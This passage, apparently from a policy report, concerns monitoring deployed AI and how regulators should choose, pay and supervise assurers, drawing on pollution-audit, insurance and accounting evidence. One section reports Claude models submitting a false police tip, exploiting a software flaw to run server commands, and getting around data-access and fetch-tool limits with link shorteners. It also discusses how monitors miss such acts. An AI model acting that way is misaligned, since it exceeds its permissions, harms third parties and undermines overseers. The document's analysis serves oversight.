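A test that raises a false alarm on 5 percent of days will do so about 17 times a year, and staff who have answered a dozen false alarms may be slow to respond to the next one. Raising the threshold to 21 flags solves that problem but lets the fault run for three weeks. Under the best rule in the table, a sensitive alarm triggers a larger test, and staff are called only if that test also suggests a fault. This requires about 17 extra samples a year.

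The calculation treats flags as independent. But a news story might prompt thousands of people to ask a chatbot about the same subject on the same day, which would make false alarms more frequent than in the table. An assurer should check any threshold against the system's past records before relying on it.

A few actions are so dangerous that detecting them even a day later is too late. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that checks for models aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Each false alarm interrupts legitimate work, so this kind of control suits actions that a company could not undo.

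### Records that nobody reads

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it on October 7.

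Anthropic took 81 days to notice the tip that the model had submitted through a government website and to tell the police. The website had a record of the tip, and Anthropic presumably had one too, but nobody had looked at either. A simple rule that alerted a person whenever a model submitted a form to a government website could have caught the tip the same day. Anthropic's classifier might well have missed it, because the task required the model to use the web. A regulator should set separate deadlines for noticing an incident and for reporting it, because better software only speeds up the noticing.

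The tip was one of several cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. Some of them would be hard to catch with a fixed rule. Shortening a link is normally harmless, so a monitor needs information about the restriction in force to identify the action as a way around it. All of these cases also arose in evaluations or internal use, which a monitor attached only to the public product would not cover.

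A search for incidents can miss records that nobody thought to include. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three hacking incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Gathering material to share with METR, an outside organization, helped Anthropic find it in August, about seven months after it happened.

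Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding known incidents is a useful check on a monitor, much like finding planted faults. This check was narrow, however, because there were only four incidents, all from tests built by the same outside partner. Claude may also share some blind spots with the models whose transcripts it reviewed.

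### What air pollution monitors reveal about timing and honesty

Air pollution regulators have long had to choose between occasional and constant checks, and economists have measured the effects of each. In the United States, monitoring sites collect particles from the air to determine whether counties meet national limits. Measuring daily costs about twice as much as measuring every sixth day, so the Environmental Protection Agency allows many sites to use the six-day schedule, whose dates it publishes a year ahead.

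*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on measured and unmeasured days. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmeasured days. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it almost disappeared after a period of clean air. On measured days, cities were also 10 percent more likely to issue warnings asking residents to cut pollution, which suggests that local governments contributed to the gap.

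The gap is unlikely to be a coincidence, because hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. When sites closed, the gap around them disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on what had been the measured days.

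An AI developer that knew when its assurer would take a sample could likewise tighten its filters that day. The assurer should choose interactions at random after they have happened, so neither the developer nor the model can prepare for the check. The EPA used a fixed calendar partly because random visits were expensive to administer, but software can draw a random sample at almost no cost. Zou's results also support checking more often when a company is close to a limit. Around sites that measured every third day, the average gap was under 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

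Constant measurement is of little use if the people who report the results can change them. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported pollution just before and just after 654 air monitoring stations in 123 Chinese cities switched to automatic monitoring on different dates. Installing new monitoring equipment would not suddenly raise actual pollution, so a sudden rise in reported pollution would suggest that earlier figures had been too low.

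Reported concentrations of PM10 particles rose by 35 percent immediately after automation and stayed higher. The results differed from city to city, which suggests that the rise was not simply due to new instruments giving higher readings than old ones. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the estimates were positive in more than 70 percent of the cities, 33 of them statistically significant. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, so residents had apparently been protecting themselves too little because they trusted the old figures.

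For AI, this is a good reason to have software send failure counts from the system to the assurer without an employee preparing them. Automated reports can still be manipulated, however. Even after automation, some Chinese officials sprayed water near the pollution sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into them. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then became much more likely to give other business to the firm that ran their monitors. After such a contract, the stations reported 3.3 to 5 percent less pollution, while satellite readings showed no significant change.

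Operators can also avoid bad readings by switching a monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Missing AI logs should therefore trigger an alert, even if the remaining records show no problems.

Zou and Fisman's team could detect these problems because satellites measured the air independently of the people on the ground. An AI regulator could get a rough equivalent by opening ordinary customer accounts and sending test requests that look like everyone else's. If the model answers 5 percent of these requests harmfully while the developer's monitor reports 0.1 percent on comparable requests, the regulator has good reason to inspect. Complaints from users and other companies can also reveal failures that test requests would not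 provoke.

### Users' privacy and what the regulator should see

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and monitoring could expose all of it. Software can do many checks, such as comparing model versions, tools and log counts, without reading conversations. When a judge model has to read them, the assurer needs only totals and a few anonymised passages. An anonymised passage about a rare disease in a small town might still identify the patient, so only a few people should see such passages.

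Deleting conversations quickly protects users but can destroy evidence. In the earlier example, one fault in twenty took more than 37 days to find. A developer that deleted everything after 30 days could not work out when such a fault began or whom it had harmed. It could instead keep ordinary conversations for 90 days, flagged ones until the investigation ends, and simple counts for years. If a business customer's contract forbids storing conversations, the monitor must check each one as it happens and keep only the verdict, which the assurer cannot verify later.

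The regulator should normally receive summaries, because a copy of every conversation would overwhelm its staff, attract hackers and give a government agency a record of what millions of citizens had asked in private. But the Chinese data show the danger of trusting a summary from an organisation that benefits from good results. The regulator should therefore be able to check a random sample of the underlying records itself. If 59 such records all match the summary, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the records are wrong. After a serious alarm, it should be able to see all the relevant records. The law should forbid officials from using these records to investigate the users.

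### Models that nobody can monitor centrally

None of this works for copies of an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy privately, remove its safeguards and keep no logs. The developer cannot see these copies, repair them or withdraw them.

Some monitoring remains possible after a model's weights are published. If the bank in the earlier example built its agent on an open-weight model, it could log and sample the agent's work as before, so a regulator can require companies that deploy or host the model to do this. Assurers can also retest the published weights, which never change, whenever someone develops a new tool or a new way of removing safeguards. A bad result could prompt a warning to companies that use the model, but the warning would not reach people who misuse it in private. The assurer should therefore test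 versions with the safeguards removed before an open-weight release, because the copies cannot be recalled afterwards.

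## Choosing and paying the assurer

Good tests and constant monitoring achieve little if the assurer who runs them has a reason to overlook the results. Assurers usually have one, because the company they check chooses them, pays them and can replace them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade. The highest goes to auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and who can enforce their access rights. Most outside audits of algorithms fall in between, because the audited company pays a separate organisation to do them.

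### How lenient assurers win clients

Suppose two assurers each charge $1 million for an audit. One tells a developer that a safeguard is inadequate, and the developer delays a launch to fix it. The other would have accepted the safeguard, so the developer can switch to that assurer next year. Other developers that hear about the delay may also avoid the strict assurer, who then has to soften her judgements, cut her price or find other work. A law can ban fees that depend on the result, as the July FRONTIER Act would have done, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still believe future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

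Assurers can honestly disagree about how to read a vague clause or how many tests are enough. If developers keep hiring the ones whose opinions suit them, the average audit becomes more lenient, even if no assurer lies.

Automated audits make it cheap for a developer to shop around for a favorable report. The developer could privately try three tools and buy a report from the vendor whose tool found the fewest faults. If each tool has 80 percent sensitivity, meaning it misses 20 percent of faults, and the tools' errors are unrelated, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one tool misses a given fault. A regulator should therefore make developers disclose every assurer they consulted and every tool they tried.

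Competition improves some parts of an audit. Developers want assurers who work quickly, protect secrets, understand the latest models and raise few false alarms, so competing assurers have good reason to improve in these areas. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the supporters' view that competing verifiers can set better technical standards than an agency and keep them current. Developers have less reason to pay for audits that catch more failures, because other people bear much of the harm from a missed failure. Competition can therefore produce better engineering but weaker audits. Assurers profit from being strict only if customers, insurers or officials can recognise a strict assurer and prefer its certificate.

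### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from another experiment with Gujarat's pollution board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a scheme, begun in 1996, that required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the board. Auditors needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

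Plants that reported paying for an audit paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), states that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses and turned to consulting because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

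The researchers studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed 233 in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In the reformed system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest received 40,000 or 35,000.

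Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Firms that worked in both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed system, so better auditors do not explain the change.

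About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the board punishes most harshly. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average reduction also partly reflects a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings. Even so, the reforms achieved more than randomly assigned extra inspections that doubled the government's inspection rate.

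The experiment introduced the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when somebody rechecks their readings. Random assignment does little good if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, and a higher fee does not stop a plant from paying for a false report on the side. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which is some evidence that they had an effect of their own. However, this compares one year with the next, so something else may have changed too.

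The underlying problem also exists outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Copying the whole package for frontier AI would be difficult. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while hardly any firms are qualified to audit a frontier model. The colleges could also measure the same chimney again with the same kind of instrument, which gave the researchers a reliable standard for the bonuses. An AI regulator would need a similar standard, such as faults it had planted itself. Simply paying assurers more for reporting more failures would encourage false alarms. Honest reports also need to have consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's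 board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so plant owners had good reason to fear a bad reading.

### Choosing an arrangement for AI

| Arrangement | How the assurer keeps her income | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | By satisfying the developer | The audit fee; little public money | Developers move to lenient assurers |
| Developer pays, regulator assigns | By staying on the regulator's list | The fee, plus officials to set prices and assign work | A low fee buys a superficial audit |
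| Levy-funded pool | By satisfying the fund | A levy on developers, plus administration | Developers gain influence over the fund |
| Mandatory rotation | By satisfying each developer until her term ends | Each new assurer must learn the company's systems | Developers choose lenient successors |
| Insurer chooses | By helping the insurer predict and prevent claims | Insurance premiums | Insurers neglect losses that they will not have to pay |

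OpenAI's plan would let developers hire their own auditors. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises it as the weakest of the recent proposals at separating developers from the people who test their models. Fathom is the nonprofit behind the IVO model. According to its website, it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations. Like Hadfield and Clark, Fathom favours having the government set outcomes and licensed firms compete, with rules on conflicts of interest. Under its plan, developers would volunteer for most checks in return for customers' trust, clearer legal treatment and access to insurance, but checks for catastrophic risks would be compulsory.

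Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary checks better than the compulsory ones. This matters because the compulsory checks cover the most dangerous failures. A company that volunteers wants a certificate its customers will believe, so it has some reason to avoid a notoriously lenient verifier, but one that is required to have a certificate may want only the easiest one the law accepts. Licensing verifiers helps only if the regulator can tell which ones are too lenient.

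If the regulator assigns assurers, developers cannot shop for one. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The proposal is more persuasive because it would restrict Anthropic's own choice of evaluator. The draw should include only assurers with the right skills, since an expert on hacking may know little about pathogens. Random assignment also makes it harder for officials to send the harshest assurer to a company they dislike.

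The regulator must also set the fee. Otherwise, an assigned assurer could charge heavily for a favourable report, or a developer who could bargain might offer too little to pay for a proper audit. The fixed fee used in Gujarat prevented both problems.

A levy goes further by ending direct payments from developers to assurers. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) supports having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading companies each contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which it estimates at $10 million to $50 million per company, to a fund that selects and pays the assessors. Five developers would provide $50 million to $250 million, compared with roughly $100 million a year for CAISI under the draft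 House bill.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, but they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial money. If contributions stayed voluntary, a company unhappy with its assessment could threaten to stop paying, so the levy should be compulsory. The levy should also count spending on rented computers, or developers that rent their data centres could pay very little.

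Rotation is a weaker reform on its own. Gujarat barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, but its auditors falsely passed 29 percent of readings because plants could choose the next auditor. Still, three former chairmen of the US securities regulator backed compulsory rotation of financial auditors around the time of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, but lawmakers did not adopt it. Koivula and Tlaie want rotation in addition to their fund. A new assurer may notice what the last one missed, so rotation is worth having once developers no longer choose the successor.

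For frontier developers, the best of these options is a compulsory levy, with the regulator assigning the assurer. It is also the closest to what worked in Gujarat. The regulator could use the same approach for the thousands of employers and lenders that use AI, by publishing a fee for each type of system and using software to pick assurers at random.

### Can insurers take the developer's place?

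AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that the people judging a developer's safety have their own money at risk. An insurer that is too lenient sells cover too cheaply and has to pay the claims. Insurers therefore have a reason to hire assurers who find real problems, and no reason to want false alarms. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) has also published a defence of insurance by an employee of an AI insurance company, who argues that once insurers have sold a policy, they profit from any further reduction in risk, which is why some car insurers offer safety training and monitor driving.

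Some AI insurers already work this way. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells cover of up to $50 million per customer. It requires customers to be certified against a standard for AI agents, with outside tests every quarter. This could be a good way to choose and pay assurers for ordinary business uses, where claims are fairly common and affordable.

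Catastrophes are much harder to insure. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. If its models had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment would be only $300,000. A test that cost $1 million a year and halved the risk would save the public an expected $50 million a year but the insurer only $150,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for it.

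Rare losses also let careless insurers stay in business. An insurer that ignored this 1 in 1,000 risk would have a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without a claim. It could offer the lowest premium throughout, and developers would have reason to choose it. Competition between insurers would then reward leniency, much as competition between assurers does now. Cyber insurance is a worrying precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff, cited by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make customers improve their security.

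A fault in one widely used model could also harm thousands of insured companies at once. Insurers normally rely on most customers not having a loss in the same year, so a single fault could exhaust their reserves. Many insurers are leaving the market instead of setting standards. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. If a law required coverage that nobody would sell, insurers would in effect ban the developer's product.

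CSIS also cites Abraham and Sharkey, two insurance law scholars who think the worries about insurability are exaggerated and expect a market to develop as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right about common claims, but a larger market would not give insurers a reason to prevent losses above their policy limits.

One remedy is to divide the largest losses into layers, as US law does for nuclear accidents. CSIS describes an industry proposal in which private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, a shared industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars would come next, and the government would cover losses above that. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that making developers share the cost of one another's disasters would encourage them to monitor each other. Sharing the cost might also give them a common interest in keeping a dangerous discovery quiet.

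AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which regulators could require as a condition of a licence. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. This guarantees that the money is there if the disaster happens, though investors would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened before.

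Trout (2024) would have the government, instead of insurers, cover AI disasters and charge developers compulsory fees based on their risk. Officials would then need assurers or inspectors to measure that risk. Trout acknowledges that the financial argument fails for existential risks, because no government could pay for those either. Insurers can help choose assurers for everyday AI systems, but they should not decide how strictly anyone checks for catastrophic risks.

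### The same few people

Even under a well-designed payment system, assurers would come from a small group of experts, many of whom have worked for the developers or would like to. Auditors in other fields often limit how much of a firm's revenue may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent. If an assurer audited all five frontier developers for equal fees and had no other clients, each would provide 20 percent of her revenue. To meet a 15 percent limit, she would have to earn at least a quarter of her revenue elsewhere, and to meet a 10 percent limit, at least half. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit. A levy would reduce her dependence on individual developers, since the fund would pay her whichever one she examined.

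An assurer should not supplement her audit fees by advising the companies she audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls acting as both auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest. An assurer who helped design a safeguard would later have to judge her own work, and she could lose the consulting contract if her report were critical. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and overlooked signs of fraud.

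Many experts own shares in AI companies, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose such holdings. They would also consider having lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved financial audits.

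An auditor who hopes to work for the developer she is auditing has a reason to please it, no matter who pays her. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which she may not work for a company she has audited. But a long ban could persuade talented engineers to skip auditing and go straight to a developer. For people moving from AI companies into auditing, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors instead of leading audits. A regulator could similarly apply the longest bans only to lead auditors, and only to jobs at companies they have audited.

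Developers can also influence assurers without paying them, for instance by giving them free use of models, as OpenAI did for METR's Hugging Face investigation. A levy should therefore cover computing as well as salaries. The regulator must also raise its own salaries. Otherwise its best testers may leave to become assurers, and it will have too few people who can check the assurers' work.

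## Supervising the assurers

Even assurers with nothing to gain from a lenient report can be careless or lack the necessary expertise, so someone has to check their work too. The supervisor may be the AI regulator or a separate public body. It admits assurers to the market, monitors them, re-inspects some of the cases they have passed, publishes the results, punishes poor work and removes assurers who do not improve.

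### Who may call herself an assurer

Assurers need no permission to do most AI work. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Brown of BABL AI says that clients cannot tell which firms can do the work. They cannot tell from an impressive LinkedIn profile whether someone has ever audited an AI system. Large companies deal with this by turning to one of a few well-known names. Brown would build accreditation first among the institutions the field lacks.

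Accreditation already exists for firms that certify management systems. A developer that wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 hires a certification body. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, examines the certification body's files and sends assessors to watch its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies from different countries evaluate one another, so that a buyer in one country can trust a certificate from another.

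Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. It bars a certifier from approving a system on which it has given advice in the past two years, and requires a check at least once a year and a full renewal every three years. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for AI. The certifier's staff must understand how organisations build and use AI systems and what harm those systems can do, and the certifier must allow enough time for the audit. A firm that has only certified information security therefore can't use the same staff for AI audits unless they have this knowledge.

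An official cannot learn how a model behaves from a certificate or from the certifier's accreditation. The accreditation body checks the certifier's procedures, the certifier checks the developer's procedures, and the developer checks the model. If the developer's test for dangerous biological knowledge is poor, the certifier and the accreditation body may do their jobs properly and still miss the problem, because they may never run the model. The certificate may also cover only one part of the company, so an official should read its stated scope first.

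Firms that test models need a different admission process. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people use "AI audit" for jobs as different as reviewing governance and measuring bias. A licence should therefore name the jobs its holder may do. Accreditors of ordinary laboratories use proficiency testing, in which several laboratories receive the same sample and the organiser compares their answers. A supervisor could similarly give every applicant the same model with planted faults and see who finds them, which reading the applicants' manuals would not show.

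Assurers' competence also goes out of date. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends regular reassessment, continuing training and a public register of assurers. The July FRONTIER Act would have gone further by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

### The Delve affair

Rules for admitting assurers work badly if nobody monitors the assurers afterwards, and the allegations about Delve show what a supervisor might miss. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period, often several months.

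In *Delve*, a post from March 2026, an anonymous customer writing as DeepDelver (2026) accused the company Delve of faking compliance. The post alleges that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions in advance and that audit firms signed them without real checks. It also alleges that the software supplied invented board minutes and records of security exercises that never took place, and that customers only had to accept them. According to DeepDelver, a customer's public security page listed measures such as data-recovery drills before the customer had done any work, and more than half of those measures were still missing at the end.

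Delve denied the claims. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company replied that it does not issue audit reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. It also denied steering customers to a small set of audit firms and said that customers could choose their own.

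The strongest public evidence is the text of the reports. An analysis of leaked documents found nearly identical language in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports had the same conclusion, word for word, including a sentence with a missing word. Honest reports often look alike too, because accountants' standards supply model wording for opinions, but they seldom omit the same word. If the leaked files are genuine, anyone can confirm the resemblance, but it does not establish who wrote the conclusions, when they wrote them or whether the auditors tested anything.

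IANS's account, published on March 31, reported allegations, a comparison of texts and a denial, but no finding of fraud by a court or regulator. The accounting profession has since responded to the wider problem. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that in May the AICPA, the US accountants' institute, issued guidance on SOC 2 risks to its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. The guidance was for the profession as a whole and did not rule on Delve's conduct.

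Each customer saw only one report, which probably looked normal. A supervisor that collected every report from the same audit firms could have found the resemblance in minutes with a simple program. It could also have asked for the drafts and checked their dates. DeepDelver alleges that the firms' conclusions existed before independent review, and a conclusion dated before the end of the period it covers is very hard to explain innocently.

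Comparing reports would have raised suspicion, but only re-inspection could have shown whether the controls existed. IANS advises companies to pick five to ten of their own security claims at random and look for the evidence. If half the claims were false, five checks would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them. Re-inspection could also have cleared Delve's customers and their auditors if the accusations were wrong.

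KPMG describes weaker audit work that a supervisor could also spot in an auditor's files. An auditor who looks at one security alert learns that the system produces alerts, but not whether staff dealt with them throughout the year. An auditor who only asks staff whether they dealt with alerts learns even less. KPMG sells SOC 2 audits and gains if customers distrust cheap ones, but its examples are sound and apply to AI. For example, one record of a filter blocking a request does not show that the filter was on all year.

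Supervisors need access to client information to oversee assurers, but an assurer's confidentiality agreement with her client could prevent it. Partnership on AI suggests that professional bodies consider standard terms in their membership agreements that give them this access. A statute could give the regulator the same right, including for assurers who don't belong to a professional body.

### Hospitals that inspectors visit twice

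Medicare, the US federal health programme for older and disabled people, has supervised private assurers in this way for decades. A hospital that wants Medicare payments must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can ask a state agency to inspect it, or it can pay a private accreditor, such as the Joint Commission, whose approval Medicare accepts. State inspectors check the accreditors by carrying out their own full surveys, called validation surveys, of a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit.

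The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, then calculates a disparity rate, the share of validation surveys in which the state found a serious deficiency that the accreditor had not found. The rate for hospitals was close to 40 percent in the mid-2010s. That looks very bad for the accreditors, though some of the gap may come from problems that arose between the two visits or from state inspectors who applied the rules more strictly.

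The disparity rate is also easy to misread, because its denominator includes hospitals with no serious deficiencies. Suppose that state inspectors visit 100 hospitals and find serious deficiencies in 45, of which the accreditor had caught only 5. The disparity rate is 40 percent, but the accreditor missed 89 percent of the failing hospitals. If the inspectors had found 80 failing hospitals and the accreditor had caught 40 of them, the disparity rate would still be 40 percent, but the accreditor would have missed only half. An AI regulator should publish both the disparity rate and the percentage of failures missed. The latter shows the assurer's sensitivity, provided that the public inspectors are right.

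CMS has also tried having state inspectors accompany the accreditor and watch. This removes the 60-day gap, but the accreditor's staff know they are being watched and may work more carefully than usual. AI regulators have a better way to remove the gap, because an assurer can preserve the exact model, settings and records she examined, and the regulator can test the same ones weeks later without warning her.

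### Inspectors who read audit files

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. Each year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects the rest at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. They then decide whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion, but do not redo the company's accounts.

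In 2023, inspectors from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. In 2024 the figure fell to 39 percent, and for the four largest US firms it fell from 26 to 20 percent. Such a deficiency does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong, because an auditor can give the right opinion by luck, just as an AI assurer can pass a safe model after a worthless test.

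Reading files costs much less than repeating an audit, and it can reveal careless work before anybody is hurt. But the inspector depends on the auditor's own records. If the accusations against Delve are true, its customers' files would have contained convincing minutes of meetings that nobody held. A regulator of AI assurers needs both methods. It can read the files for many audits and repeat the tests for a few.

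The assurer must not learn in advance which cases the supervisor will choose. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million, partly because staff had used stolen PCAOB information about forthcoming inspections to revise audit files. Some of that information came from people who had left the PCAOB to work for KPMG. An AI regulator could avoid much of this risk by having software draw the sample on the morning of the re-inspection, after the assurer has submitted its final files.

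### How many cleared cases to re-inspect

Suppose an assurer has cleared hundreds of hiring systems and 10 percent of them break the rules. A regulator that re-inspects just 29 of the cleared systems, chosen at random, has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁹) of picking at least one that the assurer should have failed. But the regulator will learn of the error only if its own inspectors recognise it.

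| Share of the assurer's errors that inspectors recognise | Chance that 29 re-inspections reveal one | Re-inspections needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 29 |
| 80 percent | 91% | 36 |
| Half | 77% | 59 |
| 1 in 17 | 16% | About 510 |

The last row is plausible. New York City's enforcement department found one case of non-compliance with the hiring law where the state Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases. A regulator with similar inspectors could re-inspect 29 cases, find nothing and wrongly conclude that its assurers were excellent. It should therefore test its own inspectors with planted faults too.

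One error in a sample of 29 justifies further investigation but not closing the assurer down. Even a good assurer that wrongly clears only 1 percent of cases has a 25 percent chance of at least one error in a sample that size. After one error, the assurer's true error rate could be anywhere from well under 1 percent to 15 percent. The regulator could draw a larger sample and find out whether the assurer misread one document or never tests for that kind of fault.

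There are too few frontier AI developers to sample 29 companies, but the regulator can instead check a sample of 29 from the several hundred findings behind a favourable audit opinion. It can also afford to repeat some whole audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-level audit costs $1 million or more, so repeating one at each of five developers would cost at least $5 million.

### Why some visits must be random

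An official with few inspectors can find more violations by sending them where complaints, odd data or an assurer's poor record suggest trouble, as Gujarat's pollution board showed. But she cannot judge how good the assurer is from visits chosen that way.

Suppose an assurer clears 1,000 hiring systems, 100 of them wrongly. Complaints concern 50 of the systems, including 20 of those wrongly cleared. A regulator that inspects only those 50 will find an error rate of 40 percent, four times the true figure, and will miss the other 80 errors. If applicants do not know that software rejected them, complaints may lead the regulator to the wrong systems. The regulator might then find no errors and overestimate the assurer's accuracy.

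Random visits avoid both mistakes. They also give every cleared case some chance of re-inspection, so assurers have to do all of them properly. If only complaints led to re-inspection, an assurer could safely neglect clients whose users rarely complain. The PCAOB selects some audits by risk and others at random, so its 39 percent figure is not an estimate for all US audits, and changes from year to year may partly reflect which audits it chose. An AI regulator should report the results of random and targeted visits separately and use only the random ones to calculate an assurer's error rate.

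### Publishing, punishing and removing

The regulator should publish how many of each assurer's cleared cases it re-inspected at random and how many errors it found, so that customers and insurers can identify strict assurers. "One error in 29" is more useful than a grade because readers can see how small the sample was. The regulator should also publish the share of each assurer's audits that clients fail. DeepDelver says Delve told customers, evidently as a selling point, that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. Hundreds of passes without a failure would give a supervisor reason to visit the assurer.

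The PCAOB publishes a report on each inspection without naming the companies whose audits it criticises. It also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm corrects them within 12 months. This gives firms a good reason to fix problems, but customers may keep hiring a firm without knowing about them. An AI regulator could reasonably keep the details of a security weakness secret for 12 months. Hiding an assurer's failed re-inspection would be harder to justify.

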